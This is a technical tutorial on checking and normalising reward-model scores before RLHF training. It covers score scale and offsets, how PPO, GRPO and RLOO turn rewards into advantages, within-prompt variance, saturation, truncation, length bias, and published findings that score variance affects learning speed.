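# Diagnosing and normalising reward models before reinforcement learning fine-tuning, including length bias

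## What a reward model's score means and how training uses it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the score, which estimates how much people would like the response. Developers build reward models because much of what they want from a language model, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal, cannot be checked against a known correct answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), even when an AI supplies the preferences.

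The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, their scale affects training, and they often rise with the length of a response regardless of its quality. Diagnosing a reward model means looking for such problems before reinforcement learning starts. Normalising it means shifting, scaling or bounding the scores so that the learning algorithm can use them.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual pipeline into three phases. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained language model to imitate good responses. In the second, that model writes pairs of responses to the same prompts, people mark the one they prefer in each pair, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. In the third, reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to train the language model, now called the policy. The policy before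 this phase is the starting policy. The reward is the number the learning algorithm receives after any shifting, scaling, clipping or penalty, so it can differ considerably from the reward model's score.

### Where training still relies on learned scores

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Much of the training for reasoning now uses these *verifiable rewards*. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks as a standard training stage.

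Learned reward models are still used for open-ended conversation. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained the same 4-billion-parameter model several times on 5,000 prompts, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. With chat prompts and a reward model, it reached a length-controlled win rate (the share of comparisons won after a statistical adjustment for response length) of 61.2% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. With mathematics prompts and a verifier, it reached 29.9%, and no verifier run exceeded 35.1%. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the two runs scored 79.2% and 79.8%. The model is small and a language model judged the chat results, but the gap in chat win rates is large.

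Production systems combine the two sources. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA sends each training sample for its Nemotron 3.5 Super model to either a verifier or a reward model. NVIDIA also trains a separate chat specialist, mainly by RLHF, and the final model then learns to copy the specialist's behaviour. The specialist's reward model is a *generative* one, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it grades. In the format described in NVIDIA's earlier *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the judge reads two responses, grades each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a judge of the same design.

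Training can also use rubrics. An AI judge marks a response against explicit criteria, and the training code combines the marks into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) presents this approach as extending reinforcement learning to tasks where answers are not simply right or wrong. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents to write research reports, with half the reward's weight on the rubric mark and the rest on formatting, citations and search behaviour.

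It is unclear whether generative judges are better than the older kind. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which they generalise better, but Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they tend to score lower on reward-model benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy may also be the wrong measure. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained against a purpose-trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained against the off-the-shelf version of the judge was rated 542.

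### From comparisons to a score

The older and still most common kind of reward model is a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Developers train it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into strengths. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

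P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training minimises the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

over the data, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. If the reward model puts the preferred response 2 points ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it puts it 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13.

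Now add to every score a constant b(x) that depends on the prompt and not on the response. The difference inside the loss becomes

[r(x,y_w) + b(x)] − [r(x,y_l) + b(x)] = r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l),

so the loss stays exactly where it was, for any choice of b(x) and any amount of data. A score of 7 on one prompt and 2 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better. The trained network does end up with some offset for each prompt, but the comparisons did not determine it. Comparisons between responses to *different* prompts would, because b(x₁) − b(x₂) does not cancel. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for collecting such data, though the usual practice is to compare within a prompt.

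Doubling every score, by contrast, raises a predicted probability of 73% to 88% and changes the loss. Disagreement among the people who label the pairs sets the scale of the scores. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each annotator perceives the true quality of a response plus a personal bias, and the difference between two of these biases follows a logistic distribution of fixed width. One point of score therefore corresponds to a fixed amount of annotator noise, so a noisier group judging the same responses would produce a reward model with smaller gaps between scores. Nothing in this derivation ties the size of a point to the scale that suits the learning algorithm.

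### The training objective and its optimum

If the policy simply chased the highest score, it would drift into responses unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where the scores mean little. The standard objective therefore charges for drift:

maximise the average of r(x,y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference, normally the starting policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. For simplicity, r is the reward model's score, used unaltered as the reward.

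The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives r = β log(π_opt/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Put that back into the objective and, for each prompt, it becomes

β log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π_opt. So the ideal policy is the starting policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its score.

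Two results follow. Adding b(x) to the scores multiplies every term for that prompt by exp(b(x)/β), and Z(x) grows by the same factor, so **a prompt-only shift leaves the optimum unchanged**. Multiplying the scores by c gives exp(c·r/β), which is the same as exp(r/(β/c)). **Multiplying the scores by c therefore equals dividing β by c.**

The second result means a correct ranking is not enough. Suppose the starting policy gives responses A, B and C equal probability, and β is 1. All three reward models below rank A over B over C.

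| Reward model | Scores of A, B, C | Optimal probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| Original, doubled | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% |
| Same ranking, uneven gaps | 2, 1.9, 0 | 49.0%, 44.4%, 6.6% |

Setting β to 2 would undo the doubling. No value of β would turn the third row into the first, because its gaps are in a different proportion. Any test that counts correctly ordered pairs would still give all three rows the same result. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) makes the general point that reward models that agree fully on rankings can still induce different policies.

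Sun and colleagues take the opposite position, that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. They are right for the use they have in mind, which is selecting good responses when the language model is in use. Best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, gives the same result under any order-preserving change to the scores, but the result of KL-regularised training can change.

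### How algorithms turn rewards into advantages

Z(x) can't be computed in practice because it sums over every possible response. Algorithms instead sample responses from the policy and make each one more or less likely in proportion to its *advantage*, meaning how much better it did than expected. The prompt-only shift matters if the algorithm uses raw rewards instead of advantages. When every score on a prompt is near 100, the algorithm makes every sampled response more likely, good or bad, and learns only from small differences between large updates. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt removes much of this noise without changing the average update. Rafailov and colleagues note that the prompt-only term doesn't affect the optimal solution, but that without it the updates can vary so much that learning becomes unstable.

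Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a second network, the value function, as its baseline. This network learns to predict the remaining reward at each token (a word or word fragment) of the response, and the advantage is roughly the outcome minus that prediction. Lambert explains that PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token before computing advantages. PPO also uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved past a set ratio. Clipping limits the size of the policy's step but does not change the reward. The value function therefore has to learn any offsets b(x) in the reward model's scores. Because it trains on squared error, scores ten times larger make its loss a hundred times larger for the same relative mistake.

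Group methods drop the value function and sample several responses to each prompt, using the group's rewards to compute the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts from each reward the average of the *other* rewards in the group. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. For four responses with rewards 5, 6, 7 and 10, RLOO gives advantages of −2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4, while GRPO gives −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. In both methods, b(x) cancels exactly. Under GRPO a common multiplier c also cancels, and since GRPO normally keeps the KL penalty as a separate term in its loss, multiplying the scores no longer acts like dividing β. This makes GRPO robust to a badly scaled reward model, but it also means that GRPO treats a group with trivial score differences much like a group with large ones.

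Many recent runs have no KL penalty. Lambert observes that researchers often turn it off for reasoning work, and Yin and colleagues set β to zero even with a reward model. The closed-form optimum then no longer describes the target. As β approaches zero, it puts all probability on the top-scoring response, but in practice the length of training and the step size determine how far the policy moves. The scale of the scores can still matter. When Yin and colleagues mixed verifier rewards of 0 or 1 with reward-model scores in one run, they divided the scores by 20 to bring the two closer in scale. Otherwise, the chat prompts could have dominated the updates.

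### Why the checks come first

Faults in a reward model's scores are rarely obvious during training and can look like badly chosen hyperparameters. Suppose a developer switches to a reward model whose scores are five times as spread out, and keeps β at 0.05 under PPO. The objective now behaves as if β were 0.01. The policy drifts far from where it started, and the developer is likely to blame the KL coefficient. With plain gradient steps, the updates would also be about five times larger, which looks like a learning rate set too high. (Adam, the usual optimiser, cancels much of a uniform change in update size, but it does not restore the balance between score and KL penalty.) Tuning can fix this run, but the developer will have to tune again whenever the reward model changes.

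Length bias is worse, because tuning β and the learning rate cannot fix it. Suppose the score is quality plus a small bonus per word. At the optimum, each response's log-probability changes by (quality + bonus × length)/β, apart from a constant for the prompt. Raising β shrinks both parts in the same proportion. The responses get shorter, which looks like success, but they also lose some of the gain in quality, and each extra word still offsets the same loss of quality as before.

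Scoring a fixed set of responses takes one pass of the reward model over each response, while even the small training runs by Yin and colleagues each took about three hours on eight GPUs. NVIDIA lists profiling the rewards before training as one of the changes to its recipe for Nemotron 3.5 Super.

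## Examining the distribution of scores before training

The check uses the planned run's own prompts, policy and scoring code, before the policy receives any update.

1. Draw a few hundred prompts at random from the training set and note what kind each one is (chat, coding, safety and so on).
2. Sample at least eight responses to each prompt from the starting policy, at the temperature and length limit that training will use.
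3. Score the responses with the code that will score them during training. Store each raw score with the response's length in tokens and a note of whether the response finished or hit the length limit.
4. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores, first for each prompt and then for all responses together.
5. Plot the scores and read the responses at both ends.
6. Damage some responses on purpose, by cutting them short, emptying them or repeating parts of them, and score them again.

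Five hundred prompts with eight responses each give 4,000 scored responses. These are worth keeping as a fixed audit set on which the developer can later check another reward model or a correction to this one.

### Why the responses should come from the starting policy

Scoring the responses in a reward model benchmark to avoid sampling from the policy can be misleading, because benchmark responses often differ far more than one policy's responses do. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark for reward models, pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from the much weaker Alpaca 7B, and correct code with buggy code. A reward model can separate such pairs easily and still give nearly equal scores to eight attempts by the same policy.

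Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to training prompts and to responses from the current policy, so accuracy measured on anything else may mislead. The same goes for the spread of scores. They define reward variance for one prompt and one policy, as the variance of the score when the response comes from that policy, and show that one reward model can produce a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another. (Low variance slows learning.)

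*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the error. Nine language models answered 497 prompts five times each, and the study estimated how useful each response would be to an average user. The prompt accounted for 44% of the variance in usefulness, the model for 7.4%, the combination of model and prompt for 24%, and repeated draws from the same model for 25%. In a pool with one response per model, the last three components all contribute to differences between responses to the same prompt, and together they make up about 56% of the variance. With a single policy, only the 25% from repeated draws contributes, so the mixed pool would overstate the policy's within-prompt variance more than twofold. The exact ratio may differ for reward-model scores, since these figures are for estimated usefulness.

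### Splitting the variance by prompt

The law of total variance divides the spread of the scores into two parts:

Var(r) = E_x[Var(r | x)] + Var_x(E[r | x]).

The first term is the within-prompt variance, averaged over prompts. The second is the between-prompt variance, the variance of the prompts' average scores. Take two prompts with four responses each:

| Prompt | Lengths (tokens) | Scores | Mean score | Variance of scores |
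|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 100, 150, 200 | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 250, 300, 350, 400 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The overall mean is 3. Each prompt's mean lies 2 points away from it, so the between-prompt variance is 2² = 4. The within-prompt variance is 0.5, and the total is 4.5. (The lengths play no part in this calculation. They matter for measuring length bias.)

The policy can learn which responses to prefer only from the within-prompt variance, 0.5. On prompt A, it can learn to favour the response that scores 6 over the one that scores 4, but it can't respond to B's low scores by answering A instead. Adding 4 to every score on B would cut the total variance from 4.5 to 0.5 without changing the optimal policy. The pooled standard deviation, 2.12, is three times the within-prompt one, 0.71, so a developer who looked only at the pooled figure would overestimate how well the reward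 model separates responses by a factor of three.

The example treats the eight scores as the whole population. With a real sample of K responses per prompt, the within-prompt variance needs a divisor of K − 1 instead of K. The variance of the prompt means is also too high on average, because means of small samples differ by chance even when the true averages are equal. Subtracting the within-prompt variance divided by K corrects this, though the result can fall slightly below zero when prompts hardly differ.

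In real reward models, a large share of the variance in scores lies between prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured six open reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human ratings. The between-prompt share was 34% to 64% for the models, compared with −1% for the human ratings. On the older HelpSteer dataset, it was 45% to 65% for eighteen reward models and AI judges, compared with 26% for the human ratings.

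A share far above the human one suggests, but doesn't prove, that the reward model has offsets b(x) that the preference data never determined. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the six shares on HelpSteer2 still ranged from 44% to 59%. Much of the clustering must therefore come from the responses, which resemble each other when they answer the same question.

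The differences in mean score between prompts also carry some information about response quality. The same researchers kept the top-scoring 30% of HelpSteer responses across all prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting an estimate of each prompt's mean score. The subtraction lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. This matters when filtering a dataset, but a policy in reinforcement learning never chooses between prompts. For reinforcement learning, a high between-prompt share of the variance is therefore a reason to distrust the pooled standard deviation, but not to reject the reward model.

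Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried a simpler way to measure the offsets, which was to score one stock reply, a polite sentence that answered nothing, under every prompt. The reply's score correlated too weakly with the prompt's mean score to be useful, at between −0.30 and 0.40 depending on the reward model.

Agreement with human labels also needs to be measured within prompts as well as overall. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined an AI judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the response it scored highest for each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

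### The mean and scale of published scores

Lambert and colleagues evaluated more than 80 models for *RewardBench*. Few of the reward models produced scores that followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, fewer produced scores centred on zero, and none did both. They left the question of which distribution suits reinforcement learning to future work.

A later comparison shows how far apart the scales can be. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) took ten open reward models and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Five of those models appear here. The standard deviations are the square roots of the published variances.

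| Reward model | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.4 | 3.46 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −9.3 | 1.01 | 0.07 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.6 | 3.09 | 1.13 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.1 | 0.18 | 1.76 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.03 | under 0.04 | 1.06 |

Most single tokens are nonsense as answers, so these figures don't predict the range of scores on real responses. But they show that reward models near the top of the same leaderboard can differ in scale by a factor of nearly 100 or more. The first two rows are successive versions from one developer, and their standard deviations differ by a factor of 3.4, so even an upgrade may require a new β.

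A mean of −30 is not a warning sign in itself, because the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary. It matters only if the training code treats zero as special, for instance by giving unfinished responses a reward of 0. With this reward model, an unfinished response would then get the highest reward in its group.

A large standard deviation isn't a sign of quality either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) warns that the average gap between preferred and rejected responses can't be compared across reward models, because each has its own scale. Dividing the gap by the reward model's within-prompt standard deviation on the audit set makes the comparison fairer. Even then, the spread may consist of differences that don't matter. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests for this by using questions with several equally correct answers and checking whether the gap between correct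 and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. A developer can add a few such prompts to the audit set ("Name a prime number below 20") and make the same comparison.

### Skew and tails

All ten of Christian and colleagues' distributions have positive skew, meaning a long tail of high scores. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to score 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and found negative skew, ranging from −0.75 to −0.22. The difference is probably due to the choice of responses. Nearly all single tokens are bad answers, with a few good ones, while a competent language model mostly writes acceptable answers and sometimes fails. The direction of the skew is therefore little use for judging a reward model without knowing which responses it scored.

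Pooling scores across prompts can also hide the shape of each prompt's distribution. In *BEACON* (2025), scores from a Nemotron reward model looked close to Gaussian when pooled, but individual prompts had different shapes, some with a tail of low scores. Eight responses are too few to measure the skew of a single prompt, since the standard error of skewness is roughly √(6/n) for n Gaussian samples. Subtracting each prompt's mean and pooling the residuals gives a usable estimate, although mixing prompts with different spreads makes the tails look heavier than they are on any one prompt.

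Tails matter because one extreme score can distort the normalisation of a whole group. Suppose seven responses score between 4 and 6 and the eighth scores −20. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which the outlier raises to more than 8, so the differences among the other seven almost vanish. A long low tail can come from a scoring fault or from responses that really did fail, and the histogram looks the same in both cases.

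Reading the extreme responses shows whether their scores are justified. Among the lowest-scoring tokens for one reward model, Christian and colleagues found fragments of computer code, which make poor answers to the question, but also the word "homosexuals", about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean. No summary statistic would have revealed that. The highest-scoring responses need at least as much attention, since training will make them more common.

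### Saturation and ties

Scores saturate when many responses get the highest or lowest possible score. This mostly affects AI judges and rubrics, which have a fixed range. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked three open language models to rate HelpSteer2 responses from 1 to 5, and the most probable rating was 5 for 55%, 77% and 69% of the responses. Averaging several ratings helps only partly. With ten sampled ratings per response, two commercial judges still scored both responses to the same prompt equally in 27% and 36% of pairs.

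*QUEST* (2026), a project to train research agents, had scores saturate at the top of the range and then at the bottom. Its judge first marked each rubric criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and about half of the totals were near the maximum. The developers then had the judge compare each report with one from a stronger teacher model. The policy was still weak, so it lost almost every comparison and the scores fell towards zero. This second failure depended on the policy as much as on the judge, so only samples from the starting policy would have exposed it in advance.

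Two useful measures of ties are the share of within-prompt pairs with equal scores and the share of prompts on which every response has the same score. High values suggest that the policy will get little guidance, but they don't prove that the judge can't tell the responses apart. Landesberg's judge tied on 67% of pairs when it scored responses one at a time, but in a separate test with two responses per prompt, direct comparison raised the share of the possible improvement it captured from 21% to 61%. Some ties are also correct, as when every response solves an easy problem.

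### Truncated, empty and repetitive responses

The reward model computes its score from the last token, which Lambert notes is often an end-of-sequence marker. A response cut off at the length limit has no such marker unless the scoring code adds one.

The end marker can strongly affect a reward model's scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how far a response's score fell when they attached it to an unrelated prompt. For most of the reward models, the drop was more than 3 standard deviations. Removing the end marker shrank the drop by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use one, so those models became much worse at detecting mismatched responses. If the scoring code omits the marker by mistake, every score in the run becomes less reliable.

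Truncation is also common enough to matter. When the same researchers sampled answers to an instruction-following benchmark, almost 9% of the responses from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model hit the length limit, compared with less than 2% of those from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

Truncated responses are longer than finished ones and may belong to harder prompts, so comparing the average scores of the two groups is not a fair test. A better test is to cut finished responses in half and compare each with its full version, with and without the end marker. The cut version should score lower by a large amount relative to the within-prompt standard deviation. If it doesn't, the policy may have little reason to finish its answers. The reward model's input limit also needs checking, since some code silently drops the end of a long input.

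To check how a reward model treats empty outputs, one can score a blank response and a content-free sentence under every prompt, and count how many real responses to the same prompt each one beats. Each should beat almost none. A blank response may reasonably do well on harmful requests, because saying nothing is better than complying. If it does well on ordinary questions, the likely causes are a formatting error or a gap in the preference data.

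A developer can test how the reward model scores repetition by copying the last paragraph of a good response onto its end several times. A higher score suggests that the policy could increase its reward by padding, though training might never reinforce padding if the starting policy hardly ever repeats itself. A lower score is only mildly reassuring, because training can produce kinds of repetition that the developer did not test.

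## Score variance and the speed of learning

A policy learns slowly when the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response it is likely to write. Razin and colleagues proved this and tested it by training language models of about 1 to 3 billion parameters. Their reward variance is the within-prompt variance for a single prompt x under a policy π, which can be written as

Var[r(x,y)] = ½·E[(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))²],

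where y and y′ are two independent responses from the policy. It therefore depends on the gaps between responses the policy would plausibly write. Accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, ignores the size of those gaps, so a perfectly accurate reward model can have almost no variance.

### Why low variance slows learning

A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The mathematics is simplest for an imaginary *tabular* policy, which has one logit for each complete response. If V is the policy's average reward on the prompt, the slope of V with respect to the logit of response y is

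π(y)·(r(y) − V).

Suppose the policy writes two responses with equal probability. If they score 1 and 0, the slopes are 0.25 and −0.25. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, the slopes are 0.005 and −0.005. The ranking is the same, but the policy moves 50 times more slowly. In general, the squared slopes add up to at most the variance of the rewards, so the gradient is never longer than their standard deviation. Because each slope includes the factor π(y), a high score has little effect if the policy almost never writes that response.

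A real language model makes hundreds of softmax choices per response and uses the same parameters for all of them, which loosens this relation. Razin and colleagues nevertheless proved a lower bound on the time t that the policy needs to raise its average reward on a prompt by γ:

t ≥ C / (average variance)^(1/3), with C = min{1 − e^(−γ/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3β))} / (8L²J²).

The average is over the training prompts and uses the starting policy. L is the maximum response length, and J measures how strongly the logits can respond to changes in the parameters during training. With no KL penalty, the second term in the minimum is 1. Cutting the average variance by a factor of 8 doubles the bound, and cutting it by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the bound by 10.

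The proof needs more than a small gradient at the start, because the gradient could grow quickly once training begins. When the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are also small, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The policy therefore changes little for some time and can't improve much by any measure, so the bound covers gains in true quality as well as in the training reward.

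The theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Its constant is also too small for the bound to predict how long a run will take. With the 512-token limit that Razin and colleagues used in their experiments, 8L² alone is about 2 million. Later work sometimes treats this minimum as an estimate of the actual training time. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) models that time as a constant times the variance to the power −1/3, and *ReDit* (2025) describes it as inversely proportional to the variance. The theorem supports neither reading, because a run with high variance can still be slow for other reasons.

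In the other direction, *MMR1* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a small enough step size η, one update on a prompt raises its average reward by at least η·c·Var/4 in expectation, where Var is the variance of the prompt's rewards. But the proof assumes that the squared length of the gradient is at least c times the variance, which is most of what one would want to prove. In a tabular policy with n equally likely responses, the squared length is the variance divided by n, so c can be extremely small when n is large.

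The extreme case, in which every response in a group gets the same reward, is less controversial. GRPO then gives every response an advantage of zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update except through any KL penalty. *Each Prompt Matters* (Shopee LLM Team, 2025) reports this problem in training a reasoning model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Sampling more responses per prompt reduced the rate of such groups by 17%, but about 5% of groups still had identical rewards after this and other changes.

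### Accuracy against variance

Razin and colleagues use the bound to show that a more accurate reward model can make learning slower. For any starting policy, they construct a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores all fall in a very narrow range, which makes learning arbitrarily slow. They also construct one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores a single good response far above the rest. With this second model, training time is roughly proportional to 1/π(y), where y is the good response, provided that the KL coefficient is small. The proof covers only tabular policies, and the result doesn't carry over to best-of-N, for which a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

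Their main experiment tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. ArmoRM, a public reward model, served as the ground truth in place of human preferences. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, with 33,135 samples for training reward models and 8,284 for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, in which some prompts had *on-policy* pairs, written by the starting policy, and the others had UltraFeedback's original responses. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs.

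The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the training prompts. This preserved every ranking within a prompt but removed nearly all the score variance on those prompts. All the reward models were put on one scale by scoring ten responses to each of 500 prompts, then subtracting the pooled mean and dividing by the pooled standard deviation.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
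|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, flattened on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Since this scaling makes the pooled variance 1, each variance in the table is also the within-prompt share of the total. About three quarters of the variance in ArmoRM's scores was between prompts, where the policy can't use it.

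They then trained the policy with RLOO for six epochs, using two responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.05, and repeated each run three times. The ground truth reward rose much more slowly with the flattened reward model than with the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, it rose faster with one of the trained reward models than with ArmoRM itself.

After one epoch, score variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward and 0.83 with the gain in ground-truth reward. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the ground-truth gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the ground-truth gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

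Part of the 0.98 correlation comes from the choice of units, because the gain in training reward is measured in pooled standard deviations. A policy that improves by one within-prompt standard deviation gains 0.79 on this scale if the variance is 0.630, but only 0.33 if it is 0.111. The gain in ground truth avoids this problem because it is measured on the same scale for every run, but its correlation of 0.83 is based on only six reward models and has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.98.

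The five trained reward models also can't separate variance from accuracy. As the share of on-policy pairs rises, so do both the variance and the accuracy on the policy's own responses, in exactly the same order. Only the flattened reward model breaks the pattern, and it has an unusual fault. On half the prompts it gives almost no guidance, so the run resembles training with ArmoRM on half the data. (Razin and colleagues report that changing the fraction of prompts or the factor of 1,000 made little difference to the trends.)

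The same problem affects a comparison in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A policy trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that outputs probabilities reached a rubric score of 0.643, while one trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts reached 0.594. This could be because probabilities can separate responses that yes-or-no verdicts would leave tied. But the smaller judge also agreed better with the reference labels (an F1 score of 0.835 compared with 0.609), so its greater accuracy could explain the result just as well.

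Razin and colleagues repeated the main experiment in four variations with the smaller Pythia-1B. The table gives Pearson correlations after one epoch.

| Set-up | Variance and training-reward gain | Variance and ground-truth gain | Variance with accuracy, and ground-truth gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (main experiment) | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different scaling of rewards | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
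| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Variance predicted the training reward fairly well every time, but its correlation with true quality was never above 0.41 in the repeats. In the last row, the five trained reward models had almost the same variance (0.685 to 0.755), so it could hardly distinguish between them. The combined measure was more reliable, though it is a plain average with no theoretical justification. There is good evidence that a reward model with very low variance on the policy's responses slows training, but much weaker evidence for using variance to choose between two reward models with variances of, say, 0.45 and 0.60.

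### Why the best reward model depends on the starting policy

The variance of a reward model's scores depends on the policy, so the reward model that gives the fastest learning can also differ between policies. Suppose reward model 1 gives a top score to response A and the lowest score to everything else, reward model 2 does the same for response B, and A and B are equally good. A policy that often writes A and almost never writes B will learn quickly from reward model 1 and hardly at all from reward model 2. The result is reversed for a policy that often writes B and almost never writes A. Razin and colleagues prove this for tabular policies with the same average quality, so a difference in quality between the policies doesn't explain the result.

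They looked for the same effect in four public reward models, using six starting policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. Three of the policies had about 1 billion parameters and three had about 3 billion. Those marked "Instruct" had already been instruction-tuned by their developer. Each entry below is the gain in ground truth after two epochs of RLOO, averaged over three runs.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
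|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changed with the policy. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which has the highest *RewardBench* score of the four, came first for four policies, and two other reward models each came first for one. Some margins are too small to matter. For Pythia-1B, the lead of 0.003 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, and all four results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct are within 0.008 of each other. The clearest change is for Llama-3.2-1B, where RM-Tulu-V2-8B came first by 0.04. That result depended on the algorithm, because the same reward model came last with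 GRPO, though by a margin within the noise.

Policies trained with RM-Gemma-2B learned quickly, but much of what they learned was wrong, because the reward model had high score variance and low accuracy. It had the highest variance for all six policies and produced the largest gain in training reward each time. With Llama-3.2-3B, training reward rose by 0.870, against 0.554 for the next highest, but the gain in ground-truth reward was the smallest of the four. RM-Gemma-2B ranked only 64% to 68% of the policies' own response pairs correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the others.

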